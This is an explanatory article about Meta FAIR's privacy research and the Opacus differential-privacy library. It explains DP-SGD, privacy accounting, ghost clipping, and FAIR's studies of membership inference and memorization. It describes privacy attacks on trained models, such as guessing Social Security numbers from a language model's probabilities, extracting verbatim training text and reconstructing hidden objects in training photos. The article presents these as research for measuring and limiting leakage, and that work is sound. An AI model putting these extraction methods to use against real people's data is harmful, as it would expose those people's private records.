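# Meta FAIR's privacy research and the Opacus differential privacy library

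## What a trained model can reveal, and what differential privacy guarantees

Opacus is an open-source library for training machine-learning models with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model may depend on any single record in its training data. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, released Opacus in August 2020 for use with PyTorch, a common framework for building neural networks. Researchers at the company, many of them in its fundamental AI research lab, FAIR, have also measured what models reveal about the people whose photographs, messages or records were used to train them.

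### How a model gives away its training data

A neural network's parameters are numbers that training adjusts until the network does well on a set of examples. A large network has room to fit the peculiarities of individual examples as well as the patterns they share, even though nobody intends it to store the examples. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts an example, therefore tends to be lower on training examples than on new ones of the same kind. An outsider can use this difference to guess whether a particular example was in the training data.

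In membership inference, an attacker who already holds a record tries to determine whether a model trained on it. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who has an image, its label and an image classifier, and must decide whether the image was in the training set. This hardly matters for a holiday photo, but if the model trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, confirming that someone's record was in the training set effectively reveals their diagnosis.

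In an extraction attack, the attacker gets the model to produce a training record without having one to start from. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that language models, given the right prompt, emit passages of their training text word for word. However, a match between output and training data does not always prove memorization. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can correctly answer a sum that was not in its training data.

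Inferring a hidden attribute falls somewhere between the two, since the attacker knows most of a record and wants the missing field. Sablayrolles and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind on text. The attacker tries different US Social Security numbers as X in the sentence "My SSN is X" and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each version. The best guess is the number that makes the sentence most probable.

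Some guesses about hidden attributes succeed because the model has learned a pattern that holds across many people. A model that has learned from thousands of patients that a certain drug goes with a certain disease will predict the disease for anyone who takes the drug, including people whose records were not in its training data. This can do real harm, but limiting the influence of any one person's record would not prevent it, and differential privacy is not designed to.

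Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about whether a particular record was in its training data. Membership is the natural thing to protect because it is the least an attacker could learn about a record. An attacker who extracts a record that only one person could have supplied also learns that the record was in the data, so a tight limit on membership inference restricts extraction too.

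### The definition, and what ε means

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 for the release of statistics from databases. The definition compares two hypothetical runs of the same procedure, one on data that includes a given record and one on data that lacks it. Training involves chance, so each run could end in many different models, some more probable than others. The two sets of probabilities have to be close. In the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

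Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The condition must also hold when D and D′ are swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the probabilities are equal. Privacy is then perfect, but the model is useless because it has learned nothing from the records.

Delta (δ) allows for rare outcomes in which the limit on the ratio fails. Abadi and colleagues want δ to be smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. At δ = 1/n, a procedure can publish one record chosen at random and still satisfy the definition with ε = 0, even though it completely exposes someone every time it runs.

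To get a feel for ε, set δ to zero and suppose that an attacker, before seeing the model, thinks it 50% likely that a certain record was in the training data. The odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of two probabilities: that of this model arising with the record, and that of its arising without it. The definition caps that ratio at e^ε, so the odds can rise to e^ε to 1 at most, and the attacker's certainty to

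e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1 this limit is 73%, and at ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is practically no limit. It also depends on the attacker's initial suspicion. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach 2.7% at ε = 1, but 96.8% at ε = 8.

Sablayrolles and colleagues saw no consensus on how small ε should be. From a slightly looser version of the same bound, they concluded that ε = 0.01 would be enough to protect membership. At that value, the attacker who started at 50% ends no higher than 50.25%. Abadi and colleagues, who had to train a network that worked, considered a single-digit ε a modest budget. In theory, the gap between those two standards covers most of the range from near-perfect protection to almost none.

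The qualification is needed because ε describes a worst case. The definition covers every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, so it has to hold for the most exposed record in the least favourable dataset, and for the most revealing model that training might produce. It also has to hold against an attacker who has the model's parameters and knows every other training record. Abadi and colleagues even let the attacker control the other records. Someone typing prompts into a chatbot has far less access and knowledge. The 99.97% figure is therefore an upper bound on how often an attack can succeed, not a forecast of how often it will. A small ε is good evidence that a record is safe, but when ε is large, experiments are the only way to learn much about the actual risk.

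The guarantee applies to a single record, and people often supply more than one. With δ = 0, the ε for a group of k records is k times the ε for one record. If a model is trained at ε = 1 per photograph, someone with eight photographs in the dataset is protected only at ε = 8. The bound on what the model adds to anyone's knowledge still holds regardless of what they later do with the finished model or learn from other sources.

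### One step of DP-SGD

Opacus meets this definition with a method from a 2016 paper by Abadi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. The method controls the influence of each example during training. They rejected the simplest option, which is to train as usual and add noise to the finished parameters, because nobody can generally say precisely how those parameters depend on one example, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

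Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The computer takes a small batch of examples and works out the gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase the loss on that batch fastest. It then moves them a little the opposite way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The private version, DP-SGD, changes what happens inside each step:

1. Sample a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability L/N, so that the batch holds L examples on average. This is Poisson sampling.
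2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch, the per-sample gradient.
3. Clip each one to a maximum length C, the clipping norm, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
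6. Divide by L to get a noisy average.
7. Update the parameters by a small step against that average.

A model with two parameters is small enough to work through by hand. Let C = 1 and L = 2, and suppose the batch happens to contain two examples, with gradients (3, 4) and (0.6, 0). The first has length 5, the square root of 9 + 16, so clipping divides it by 5 to give (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The second has length 0.6, which is under the limit, so it stays the same. The sum is (1.2, 0.8). With σ = 1, the noise might be (−0.5, 0.3). Adding it to the sum gives (0.7, 1.1), and dividing by L gives an average of (0.35, 0.55). At a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by (−0.035, −0.055).

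Removing the first example from the batch changes the clipped sum, before noise, by a vector of length 1. Without clipping, the change would have length 5, and removing some other example might cause a change of length 500. Clipping limits every example's contribution to the same maximum length, C, so developers can choose the right amount of noise to mask any one of them. Each example's gradient has to be clipped separately, because clipping only the average would still let one extreme example determine the direction of the whole step. In ordinary training, where developers often clip gradients for stability, clipping the average is usually enough.

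Facebook AI's *Introducing Opacus* (2020) adds that the examples with the largest gradients tend to be outliers, and that a model is most likely to memorize these. Clipping therefore most reduces the influence of the records that most need protection. The noise averages zero, so it tends to cancel out over many batches, while whatever the examples have in common keeps adding up. Clipping and noise still hinder learning, though. In the hand calculation, clipping cut the first example's influence on the model by four fifths, and if that example was unusual but correct, the model lost useful information.

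A single training step reveals little, but a training run has thousands of steps, and each adds to the privacy loss. A privacy accountant tracks the total and gives ε for a chosen δ. Much of Abadi and colleagues' advance was a better way to calculate this total. For a run of 10,000 steps, with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best general theorem available until then gave ε ≈ 9.34. Their method, the moments accountant, gave ε ≈ 1.26. Leaving δ aside, this lowers the ceiling for the attacker who starts at 50% from 99.99% to about 78%. The training and the model are the same in both cases, which is another reason to treat ε as a proven bound on leakage rather than a measurement of it.

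### The people and the teams

In *Opacus*, the 2021 paper that describes the library, Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues credit DP-SGD to Abadi's team but trace it back to earlier work by Shuang Song and by Raef Bassily, each with co-authors. One of Song's co-authors in 2013 was Kamalika Chaudhuri, who later did much of the FAIR research on memorization. Ilya Mironov, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, was at Google Brain until 2019, according to Facebook AI's staff page, and then moved to Facebook.

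Mironov and Davide Testuggine, both applied research scientists, signed the announcement of Opacus on 31 August 2020. InfoQ's *Facebook Open-Sources Machine-Learning Privacy Library Opacus* credited the release to FAIR, as later accounts often do. The 2021 paper lists its twelve authors under Meta AI, which is broader than FAIR, and this is a good reason not to call the library a FAIR product.

FAIR was founded in 2013 (India TV, 2025). Two groups of its researchers matter most for this subject. The Paris group around Alexandre Sablayrolles and Pierre Stock did the early work on membership inference, some of it jointly with Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The other formed around Chaudhuri, Chuan Guo and Saeed Mahloujifar, and Chaudhuri's publication list includes joint papers with Guo from 2022 onwards. The boundaries between the groups were loose. Sablayrolles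 was one of the three lead authors of the Opacus paper, and Stock wrote with Guo and Chaudhuri in 2023.

Meta has since reorganized its AI work more than once. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put FAIR inside a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. When the company split its AI group into four teams later that year, Robert Fergus stayed on as head of FAIR, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, as India TV reported. In 2026 it laid off 8,000 employees across the company and transferred 7,000 to AI teams, according to Chandler (2026) in *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams*.

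Less is documented about the privacy researchers themselves. Morris and colleagues listed Chaudhuri, Guo, Mahloujifar and Narine Kokhlikyan at FAIR in August 2025, after the move into the new division. Niloofar Mireshghallah worked on the privacy of language models in FAIR's Alignment group from May to November of that year and then left. Chaudhuri, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and Mireshghallah have a joint paper at a 2026 conference, but conference papers come out months after the work, so this doesn't show where any of them works now. Chaudhuri (2025), in *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, described a shift in privacy research from protecting training data to stopping AI agents from misusing the personal information that users give them.

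Opacus is still under development. Iden Kalemaj, who joined Meta's Central Applied Science team in 2024, contributes to it. Meta PyTorch's *Releases* page lists version 1.6.0 as released on 5 May 2026.

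## How Opacus trains a PyTorch model with differential privacy

An ordinary PyTorch training script sets up three objects: a model, which holds the parameters; a data loader, which supplies batches of examples; and an optimizer, which updates the parameters. A loop then takes one batch after another, computes the loss and its gradient, and runs the optimizer. To make this private, a developer adds two statements before the loop:

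```
engine = PrivacyEngine()
model, optimizer, loader = engine.make_private(
    module=model, optimizer=optimizer, data_loader=loader,
    noise_multiplier=1.0, max_grad_norm=1.0)
```

The last two arguments are the noise multiplier σ and the clipping norm C. The call returns modified versions of the three objects, and the training loop stays the same. Developers who prefer to set a privacy budget can instead call `make_private_with_epsilon()`, which calculates σ from a target ε and δ and the number of passes over the data.

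### What changes in the model, the optimizer and the data loader

PyTorch normally adds up the gradients of a batch as it computes them, so a script can't access each example's gradient separately. Opacus wraps the model and attaches hooks, small functions that PyTorch runs whenever data passes through a layer. On the forward pass, from input to prediction, a hook saves the numbers entering each layer, known as activations. On the backward pass, from the loss back towards the input, another hook saves the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, one example's gradient is a table of every activation times every output gradient. Opacus computes these tables for the whole batch at once. In an Opacus tutorial, a layer with 16 inputs and 8 outputs normally has a single 8-by-16 gradient, and a batch of ten examples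 produces ten such tables.

This works only if each example has its own gradient. Batch normalization, a common layer in image models, rescales each example using the mean and variance of its whole batch, so changing one example alters the outputs for all the others. Clipping then no longer limits one record's influence to C. A commenter in a PyTorch forum thread, *Opacus' Problem with Batch Norm vs TFP*, put the worst case at C times the batch size, which would require 1,000 times as much noise for a batch of 1,000. Opacus therefore rejects models with batch normalization, though it can replace some incompatible layers with close equivalents. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the check isn't exhaustive. If a developer writes a custom layer that mixes examples another way, Opacus may train the model normally and report an ε that has no basis.

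The new optimizer clips the gradients, adds noise, and divides the result by the expected batch size. It can't use the actual size because the amount of noise must not depend on which examples are in the batch.

The actual batch size varies because the new data loader uses Poisson sampling. An ordinary loader shuffles the data and splits it into equal batches, so every example appears exactly once per pass. With Poisson sampling, an example may appear twice in a pass or not at all. In the tutorial, a dataset of 100 examples with a target of ten per batch produced batches of between 2 and 13 examples.

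When a large batch doesn't fit in memory, developers often process several small batches and add up the gradients before updating the model. Opacus raises an error if a script does this with Poisson sampling, because the same example can appear in two small batches, so together they aren't equivalent to one large Poisson batch. Its BatchMemoryManager instead draws the large batch first and then splits it into pieces that fit in memory.

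### Why Poisson sampling matters

If each batch contains about 1% of the data, a given record has a 99% chance of being left out of a particular step, and an attacker who sees the update doesn't know whether the record was used. This uncertainty protects the record, so the privacy accountant calculates a much smaller ε. The calculation assumes that every batch is drawn independently. Shuffling breaks that assumption because a record missing from the first 99 of 100 batches must be in the last one.

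Chua, Ghazi and colleagues at Google (2025) found in *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* that, over 10,000 steps with little noise, shuffling protected records barely better than going through the data in a fixed order, and gave a much higher ε than Poisson sampling. They say most DP-SGD software shuffles the data but reports ε as if it had used Poisson sampling. They name Opacus as a notable exception, but add that its method is inefficient for datasets too large to fit in memory.

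Opacus users can also turn Poisson sampling off. The *Privacy Engine* reference page says that this doesn't match the accounting but "can be a good approximation" where Poisson sampling is unfeasible. The Google results make that claim hard to defend at low noise levels. An NVIDIA tool that draws on Opacus's accounting leaves Poisson sampling off by default, although its documentation describes the setting as needed "for proper DP accounting".

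The guarantee also depends on random numbers that an attacker can't predict. Computers usually generate them by formula from a starting value, and an attacker who worked out the sequence could subtract the noise. Opacus has a secure mode, off by default, that uses a slower cryptographic generator for the noise and the batches. It also blocks some attacks that exploit rounding. If only the batches are predictable, training is still private but loses the benefit of sampling, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cryptographically Secure RNG in Opacus*.

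### How the accountant arrives at ε

After every step, the accountant records the noise multiplier and the sampling rate. Opacus's original accountant converts this history into ε by way of Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov proposed in 2017. Let P and Q be the probability distributions of the outcome with and without a given record. For a number α greater than 1, called the order, the Rényi divergence is

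D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α]

ε limits the ratio P(x)/Q(x). The Rényi divergence averages a power of this ratio over all outcomes, so a higher order gives more weight to rare outcomes that reveal a lot. A procedure satisfies (α, ρ)-Rényi differential privacy if the divergence of order α is at most ρ for any two neighbouring datasets, in either direction.

Rényi costs at the same order simply add up over the steps. Mironov, Kunal Talwar and Li Zhang worked out the cost of one step in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019). For a sampling rate q and a whole-number order, it is

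ρ = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)), summed over k from 0 to α

At the end, the accountant converts the total into ε for the chosen δ. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) gives this rule, a refinement of Mironov's own:

ε = ρ + ln((α − 1)/α) − (ln δ + ln α)/(α − 1)

An example in Opacus' *Compute DP-SGD Privacy* uses a sampling rate of 1%, σ = 1, 300 steps and δ = 0.00001. At order 5, each step adds about 0.00047 to the Rényi divergence bound, so 300 steps add 0.141. Converting the bound to ε adds 2.25, for an ε of 2.39. Mironov's original conversion rule would give 3.02. The total is higher at order 2, where the steps add 0.05 and the conversion more than 10, and at order 10, where the steps add 11.5 and the conversion less than 1. Each order gives a valid upper bound on ε, so the accountant computes several and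 reports the lowest.

The example tries only five orders: 2, 5, 10, 20 and 100. Order 8, which isn't among them, gives an ε of 1.48 for the same training run. In normal use, the accountant has a list of 151 orders between 1.1 and 63, including 8, according to Opacus's published source code.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that converting Rényi DP bounds to ε loses some precision, even at the best order. Accountants that numerically track the whole distribution of the privacy loss can give a smaller provable ε. Meta PyTorch added one, the PRV accountant, to Opacus in version 1.3 (2022), and it is now the default.

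### Speed and memory

The simplest way to get per-sample gradients is to process examples one at a time, but this wastes a graphics processor (GPU), which is built to handle many at once. Yousefpour and colleagues timed Opacus against PyVacy, a library that works this way, on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. PyVacy took about 110 seconds per pass over the data at every batch size, while Opacus took 15.8 seconds with batches of 16 and 0.21 seconds with batches of 2,048.

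The price of this speed is memory. Suppose that a layer has p parameters, that a batch has b examples, and that each example takes up m numbers for its inputs, label and outputs. Ordinary training stores the data, the parameters and one gradient:

bm + 2p

Opacus stores a gradient for every example:

bm + (1 + b)p

With a million parameters, 100 examples and m = 1,000, this comes to 101.1 million numbers instead of 2.1 million, or 48 times as many. In measurements, the factor reached 129 for linear layers and 334 for embedding layers, which turn words into vectors.

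The same team compared running times in December 2021, using networks with at most 1.1 million parameters. On three of the four tasks, private training with Opacus took 2 to 2.9 times as long as plain PyTorch. On the fourth, which used an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, it took 25 to 30 times as long. Opacus had to use its own version of the LSTM layer, which was up to 11 times slower than PyTorch's even without privacy. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models people want to train are thousands of times larger and memory has become a tighter limit than running time.

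### Ghost clipping

To clip a gradient, Opacus needs to know only its length. Ghost clipping finds the length without building the gradient. Ian Goodfellow proposed the underlying idea for simple layers in 2015, and Xuechen Li and co-authors later extended it to language models. Opacus has offered it since version 1.5 in July 2024. PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* describes the procedure:

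1. Run the forward pass and keep each example's loss separate.
2. Run a backward pass. At every layer, compute the squared length of each example's gradient. Add these up over the layers and take the square root to get the example's total length, n.
3. Give each example the weight min(1, C/n).
4. Multiply each loss by its weight, add up the results, and run a second backward pass on the sum.
5. Add noise and update the parameters as before.

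The second backward pass works because the gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their gradients. If an example's gradient is five times as long as the clipping limit, its loss gets a weight of one fifth, and PyTorch's usual batch computation produces the sum of the clipped gradients directly.

In a linear layer with one input vector per example, the length of an example's gradient equals the length of its activations times the length of its output gradients, so it can be computed without forming the full gradient. For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and the output gradients are (1, 2, 2), their lengths are 5 and 3, and the product is 15. The full gradient has six entries (3, 4, 6, 8, 6 and 8) whose squares add up to 225, so its length is also 15. This method saves almost no work with six entries, but it saves much more in a layer with 5,120 inputs and 2,560 outputs,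 where each example's gradient has about 13 million entries.

Text needs a more elaborate version, because a passage sends many vectors through the same layer, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The passage's gradient is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, and these can reinforce or cancel each other. If a second token has activations (3, 4) and output gradients (−1, −2, −2), its gradient also has length 15, but the sum of the two is zero. The correct squared length is

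Σ_s Σ_t (a_s · a_t)(g_s · g_t)

where a and g are the activations and output gradients, and s and t each run over all the tokens. This means comparing every token with every other. At 512 tokens, that is 262,144 pairs per passage, so for long texts and narrow layers it can be cheaper to build the gradient after all. For layers that ghost clipping doesn't support, Opacus builds the per-sample gradients one layer at a time, measures them and immediately discards them.

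The PyTorch post reports a test on BERT, a language model with more than 100 million parameters, of which the developers trained the last 7.6 million on a 16 GB GPU. Peak memory was as follows:

| Method | 32 examples | 512 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 236 MB | 5.27 GB | 12.7 GB |
| DP-SGD with stored gradients | 1,142 MB | out of memory | out of memory |
| DP-SGD with ghost clipping | 362 MB | 5.27 GB | 12.7 GB |

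At the largest size, a step took 5 seconds with ghost clipping and 4.2 seconds without privacy. The gap is small partly because most of the model was frozen and the forward pass took up most of the time.

### Larger language models

Ghost clipping doesn't help if the model itself is too big for one GPU, and neither does Opacus's older multi-GPU method, which puts a full copy of the model on each GPU. Fully sharded data parallelism splits the parameters, gradients and optimizer data among the GPUs, and each GPU fetches a full layer only while working on that layer. Each GPU handles its own examples, so it can measure their gradients locally, and it adds noise only to the gradients for its own share of the parameters.

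PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* reports tests with Llama-3 8B, a Meta language model, on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The developers fine-tuned 7.5 billion of its roughly 8 billion parameters. When each GPU held a full copy of the model, the GPUs ran out of memory even at one example each. Sharding the model across the GPUs let each hold eight examples, and together they processed 6,442 tokens a second.

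LoRA has much lower overhead. It freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, here with 6.8 million parameters in total. With stored per-sample gradients and a full copy of the model on each GPU, private training processed 17,530 tokens a second, only 4% below the 18,311 of ordinary training. Ghost clipping, the newer method, processed only 11,602 in the same setup because it adds a backward pass and saves little memory when there are so few trainable parameters.

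Lower numerical precision also saves time and memory. PyTorch's *Introducing Mixed Precision Training in Opacus* reports that storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 roughly halved peak memory and made training steps two to six times faster. However, 16-bit training reduced accuracy when the developers trained BERT's last layers privately. Mixed precision, which keeps the stored parameters at 32 bits, avoided this drop in accuracy but saved less time and memory. For LoRA on a model with 8 billion parameters, 16-bit training processed 3.4 times as many examples per second as 32-bit training, while mixed precision processed 1.1 times as many.

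### How easy private training is in practice

Opacus' *Introduction* promises "minimal code changes" and "little impact on training performance". The LoRA result supports the performance claim, but only in a favourable case. In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), from the University of Helsinki and NVIDIA, trained every parameter of a range of image models. They found that Opacus without ghost clipping processed 2.6 to 3.2 times fewer examples per second than ordinary training on vision transformers, and 4 to 8 times fewer on ResNets, an older design. On one mid-sized model, a 40 GB GPU could hold 35 examples at a time with Opacus, compared with 268 without privacy.

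Ghost clipping in another library raised the limit to 257, and efficient clipping methods cut the extra computation roughly in half. The team left out Opacus's own version because it was not yet ready for production. They also found that many DP-SGD implementations skip Poisson sampling, and they had to add it to the other libraries to make the comparison fair. Some of the speed that developers report for private training may therefore come from weaker privacy.

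The claim that Opacus needs minimal code changes is more accurate, at least for standard models. Wrapping a model can cause problems with Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library of language models, because the wrapped model fails type checks and its parameters have new names. Version 1.6.0, from May 2026, lets developers attach the hooks without wrapping the model. It also added sharding, mixed precision and a trial version of tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers among GPUs. Even when the code is short, developers still have to get many things right, including the sampling, the random numbers and any custom layers, and mistakes in these may not raise an error.

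Opacus itself has had such mistakes. Meta PyTorch's release notes for version 1.6.0 list a fix to how Opacus calculates ε and noise under adaptive clipping, an option that adjusts the clipping norm during training. They don't give the error's size or direction, so anyone who used the option earlier would have to recalculate. Two releases in 2025 fixed faults in ghost clipping, one in the clipping operation and one in how it measured the gradients of bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. If the software underestimates a gradient's length, the clipped gradient can still be longer than C. The noise is then too small to hide it, but the accountant calculates the same ε because it uses only σ and the sampling rate.

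*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) provides computer-checked proofs of the rules that convert Rényi privacy losses into ε. These proofs can rule out some errors in the mathematics, but they do not cover the Python code that clips the gradients, draws the batches and adds the noise.

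## How FAIR measured membership inference and memorization

An ε value limits how much a model can leak, but many models don't have one. Researchers have to attack a model to measure how much it actually leaks. In 2019, FAIR and Inria looked for the best possible membership inference attack on image classifiers. Later FAIR studies tried to measure what models retain about particular photographs and passages of text.

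### The best possible membership attack

Sablayrolles and colleagues started from an assumption about chance in training, namely that the probability of ending up with parameters θ is

P(θ) ∝ e^(−L(θ)/T)

where L(θ) is the total loss on the training data. Models with a low loss are more likely. The temperature T sets how much chance matters: near zero, training almost always ends at the model with the lowest loss.

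Under this assumption, adding an example z to the training data multiplies the probability of each model by e^(−ℓ/T), where ℓ is that model's loss on z, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Comparing the probability of the finished model with and without z gives a score:

s = (τ(z) − ℓ)/T

Here τ(z) is roughly the typical loss on z for models that weren't trained on it. An attacker who initially gives z a 50% chance of being in the training data, and who knows the rest of that data, should revise the chance to 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An attacker who doesn't know the rest has to average over what it could be.

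Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on each of two cat photos, and T = 1. The first is an ordinary portrait, and models that weren't trained on it typically have a loss of 0.25 on it. Its score is 0.05, so the attacker's estimate rises only slightly, to 51%. The second shows a cat from below, through a glass table, and its typical loss is 2.2. Its score is 2, which raises the estimate to 88%.

The score depends on the model only through its loss on z. Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that an attacker who can obtain this loss gains nothing from seeing the parameters as well.

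Nobody can calculate τ(z) exactly, because that would mean averaging over every model that training might produce. The simplest approximation uses the same τ for every example and flags any example whose loss falls below it. A more fine-grained approximation estimates τ separately for each example. To do this, the attacker trains reference models on similar data and uses them to estimate how hard the example is.

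The team tested both methods on a small network trained on 15,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Half of the test cases were training images, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The single threshold was right 77.1% of the time, and individual thresholds from 30 reference models were right 77.6% of the time. An earlier attack by Reza Shokri and co-authors had reached 73.9%. The team attributed the small gain from individual thresholds to the difficulty of estimating them for such varied images.

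They then trained two larger networks on half of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photos in 1,000 categories. For comparison, they used a crude attack that flags an image whenever the network classifies it correctly. The table shows how often each attack was right:

| Random changes to images during training | ResNet-101: crude attack | ResNet-101: loss threshold | VGG-16: crude attack | VGG-16: loss threshold |
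|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 90.8% |
| Flips and slight crops | 69.5% | 77.4% | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| Flips and stronger crops | 65.4% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 64.3% |

Developers routinely flip and crop training images to improve accuracy on new ones. In these experiments, flipping and cropping also removed most of the advantage that attacks using the loss had over attacks that only checked whether the network classified an image correctly. Both kinds of attack still did much better than guessing, because the networks classified training images correctly more often than other images.

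### What an average hides, and what the parameters add

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and co-authors argued against judging attacks by average accuracy. An attack that identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest is right 50.25% of the time. That is barely better than chance, but the attack exposes 10,000 people in a training set of a million. Carlini's team proposed measuring how many training records an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few others. Their attack, LiRA, compares the model's loss on an example with the losses of reference models that did and didn't train on it.

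*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) measured the difference on a small network trained on shopping records. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the records outside the training data, an attack that used only the loss found 0.97% of the training records, no better than chance, while LiRA found 4.7%. The calibration that added half a point to average accuracy on CIFAR-10 can therefore matter a great deal for the most exposed records.

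Suri and colleagues mainly disputed the 2019 conclusion about parameters. The distribution it assumed fits a special training method that injects carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes larger steps and stops after a finite number of them. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, they derived a different best score, which also depends on gradients and the curvature of the loss, and an attacker needs the parameters to compute these. The two most important added terms measure how far the record would have moved the parameters and whether it would have moved them in the same direction as the rest of the data. The derivation also relies on assumptions, including that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped near the end of training.

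An attack based on this score found 13.7% of the training records in the shopping data at the same 1% error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, it found 7.5%, against LiRA's 1%. It did slightly better than LiRA on one set of small images and slightly worse on another. All the networks were tiny, because the calculation needs far more computing power as models grow.

The new attack also needs access to every other training record, and it did far worse without that access. To separate the two advantages, the team gave a loss-based attack the same access on a smaller version of the shopping data. The new attack ranked a random training record above a random outside record 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the loss-based attack and 77% for LiRA, which did not have access to the other records.

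The 2019 conclusion therefore fails for the way people actually train networks, but an outsider will rarely have the parameters and training data needed to exploit this. A company auditing its own model has both. Differential privacy also assumes an attacker who has both, so attacks that use them are a useful test of how close real leakage comes to ε.

### Déjà vu in image models

Membership inference tells an attacker only whether an example was in the training data. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) asked what else an attacker could learn about a training photo. The researchers, from FAIR, the University of California San Diego and the Montreal institute Mila, studied self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. These models turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of different crops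 of the same photo similar. This teaches the model to associate ducks with water, but the model may also memorize which particular duck appeared with a particular patch of water.

Their test separates the two:

1. Split ImageNet into three parts. Train a target model on the first and a reference model on the second, and keep the third as a public collection.
2. Take a photo from the target model's training data and cut out a piece of background that doesn't include the main object.
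3. Use the target model to find the public photos whose embeddings are closest to that of the background. Their labels provide a guess at the missing object.
4. Make the same guess with the reference model, which never saw the photo, and compare how often each model is right.

The reference model is often right too, since a crop showing a basketball player suggests a basketball. Only the target model's success beyond the reference model's counts as memorization. In one case, the crop showed only water and the hidden object was a dam. The reference model retrieved pictures of sea turtles and submarines, while the target model retrieved pictures of dams.

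Most of the experiments used VICReg, a popular self-supervised training method. The target model's predictions were correct for nearly 95% of the photos in the 1% where it was most confident. After 1,000 passes over the data, only the target model could identify the object in more than 15% of the photos. Only the reference model could do so in under 5%, which must be luck. Meehan and colleagues subtracted the second percentage from the first and concluded that the target model had memorized at least 10% of its training set in this sense.

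The results varied widely with the training method. Among each model's most confident fifth of guesses, the target's lead over the reference was more than 30 percentage points for VICReg and Barlow Twins, and 8 points for BYOL, slightly less than for an ordinary classifier trained with labels. VICReg's lead roughly tripled when training was extended from 250 to 1,000 passes. A standard check for overfitting, which compares accuracy on training and new images, barely changed over the same period, so developers who relied on it would have missed the problem.

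These figures probably overstate the risk from models in normal use. They come from the network's final layers, which developers often remove before reusing the model for another task. Removing those layers reduced the effect considerably, although the team could still reconstruct some training images. An attacker also needs the exact background of a training photo, and someone who has that may well have the whole photo.

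In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (2024), Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, all at FAIR, extended the test to models that match pictures with captions. They used a training photo's caption to retrieve public images and counted how many objects from the original photo appeared in them. They again subtracted a reference model's score, since a caption about a kitchen is likely to retrieve images with a sink whether or not the model was trained on the photo.

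Memorization fell as the training data grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs. Meehan and colleagues had found almost no such effect between 100,000 and 500,000 images, but they used different models and a much narrower range of dataset sizes. Jayaraman and colleagues still found a few strongly memorized pairs in a model trained on 10 million, so some examples were again exposed even though average memorization was low.

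Hiding a random 30% of each caption's words during training reduced memorization most. Memorization was measured as the share of pairs on which the target model retrieved objects more precisely than the reference model, minus the share on which it retrieved them less precisely. Hiding words cut this difference from 9.1 to 3.4 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet dropped only from 25.2% to 24.1%. The improvement is empirical and doesn't come with a guarantee like the one for ViP, an image model that Guo and Chaudhuri helped train with differential privacy.

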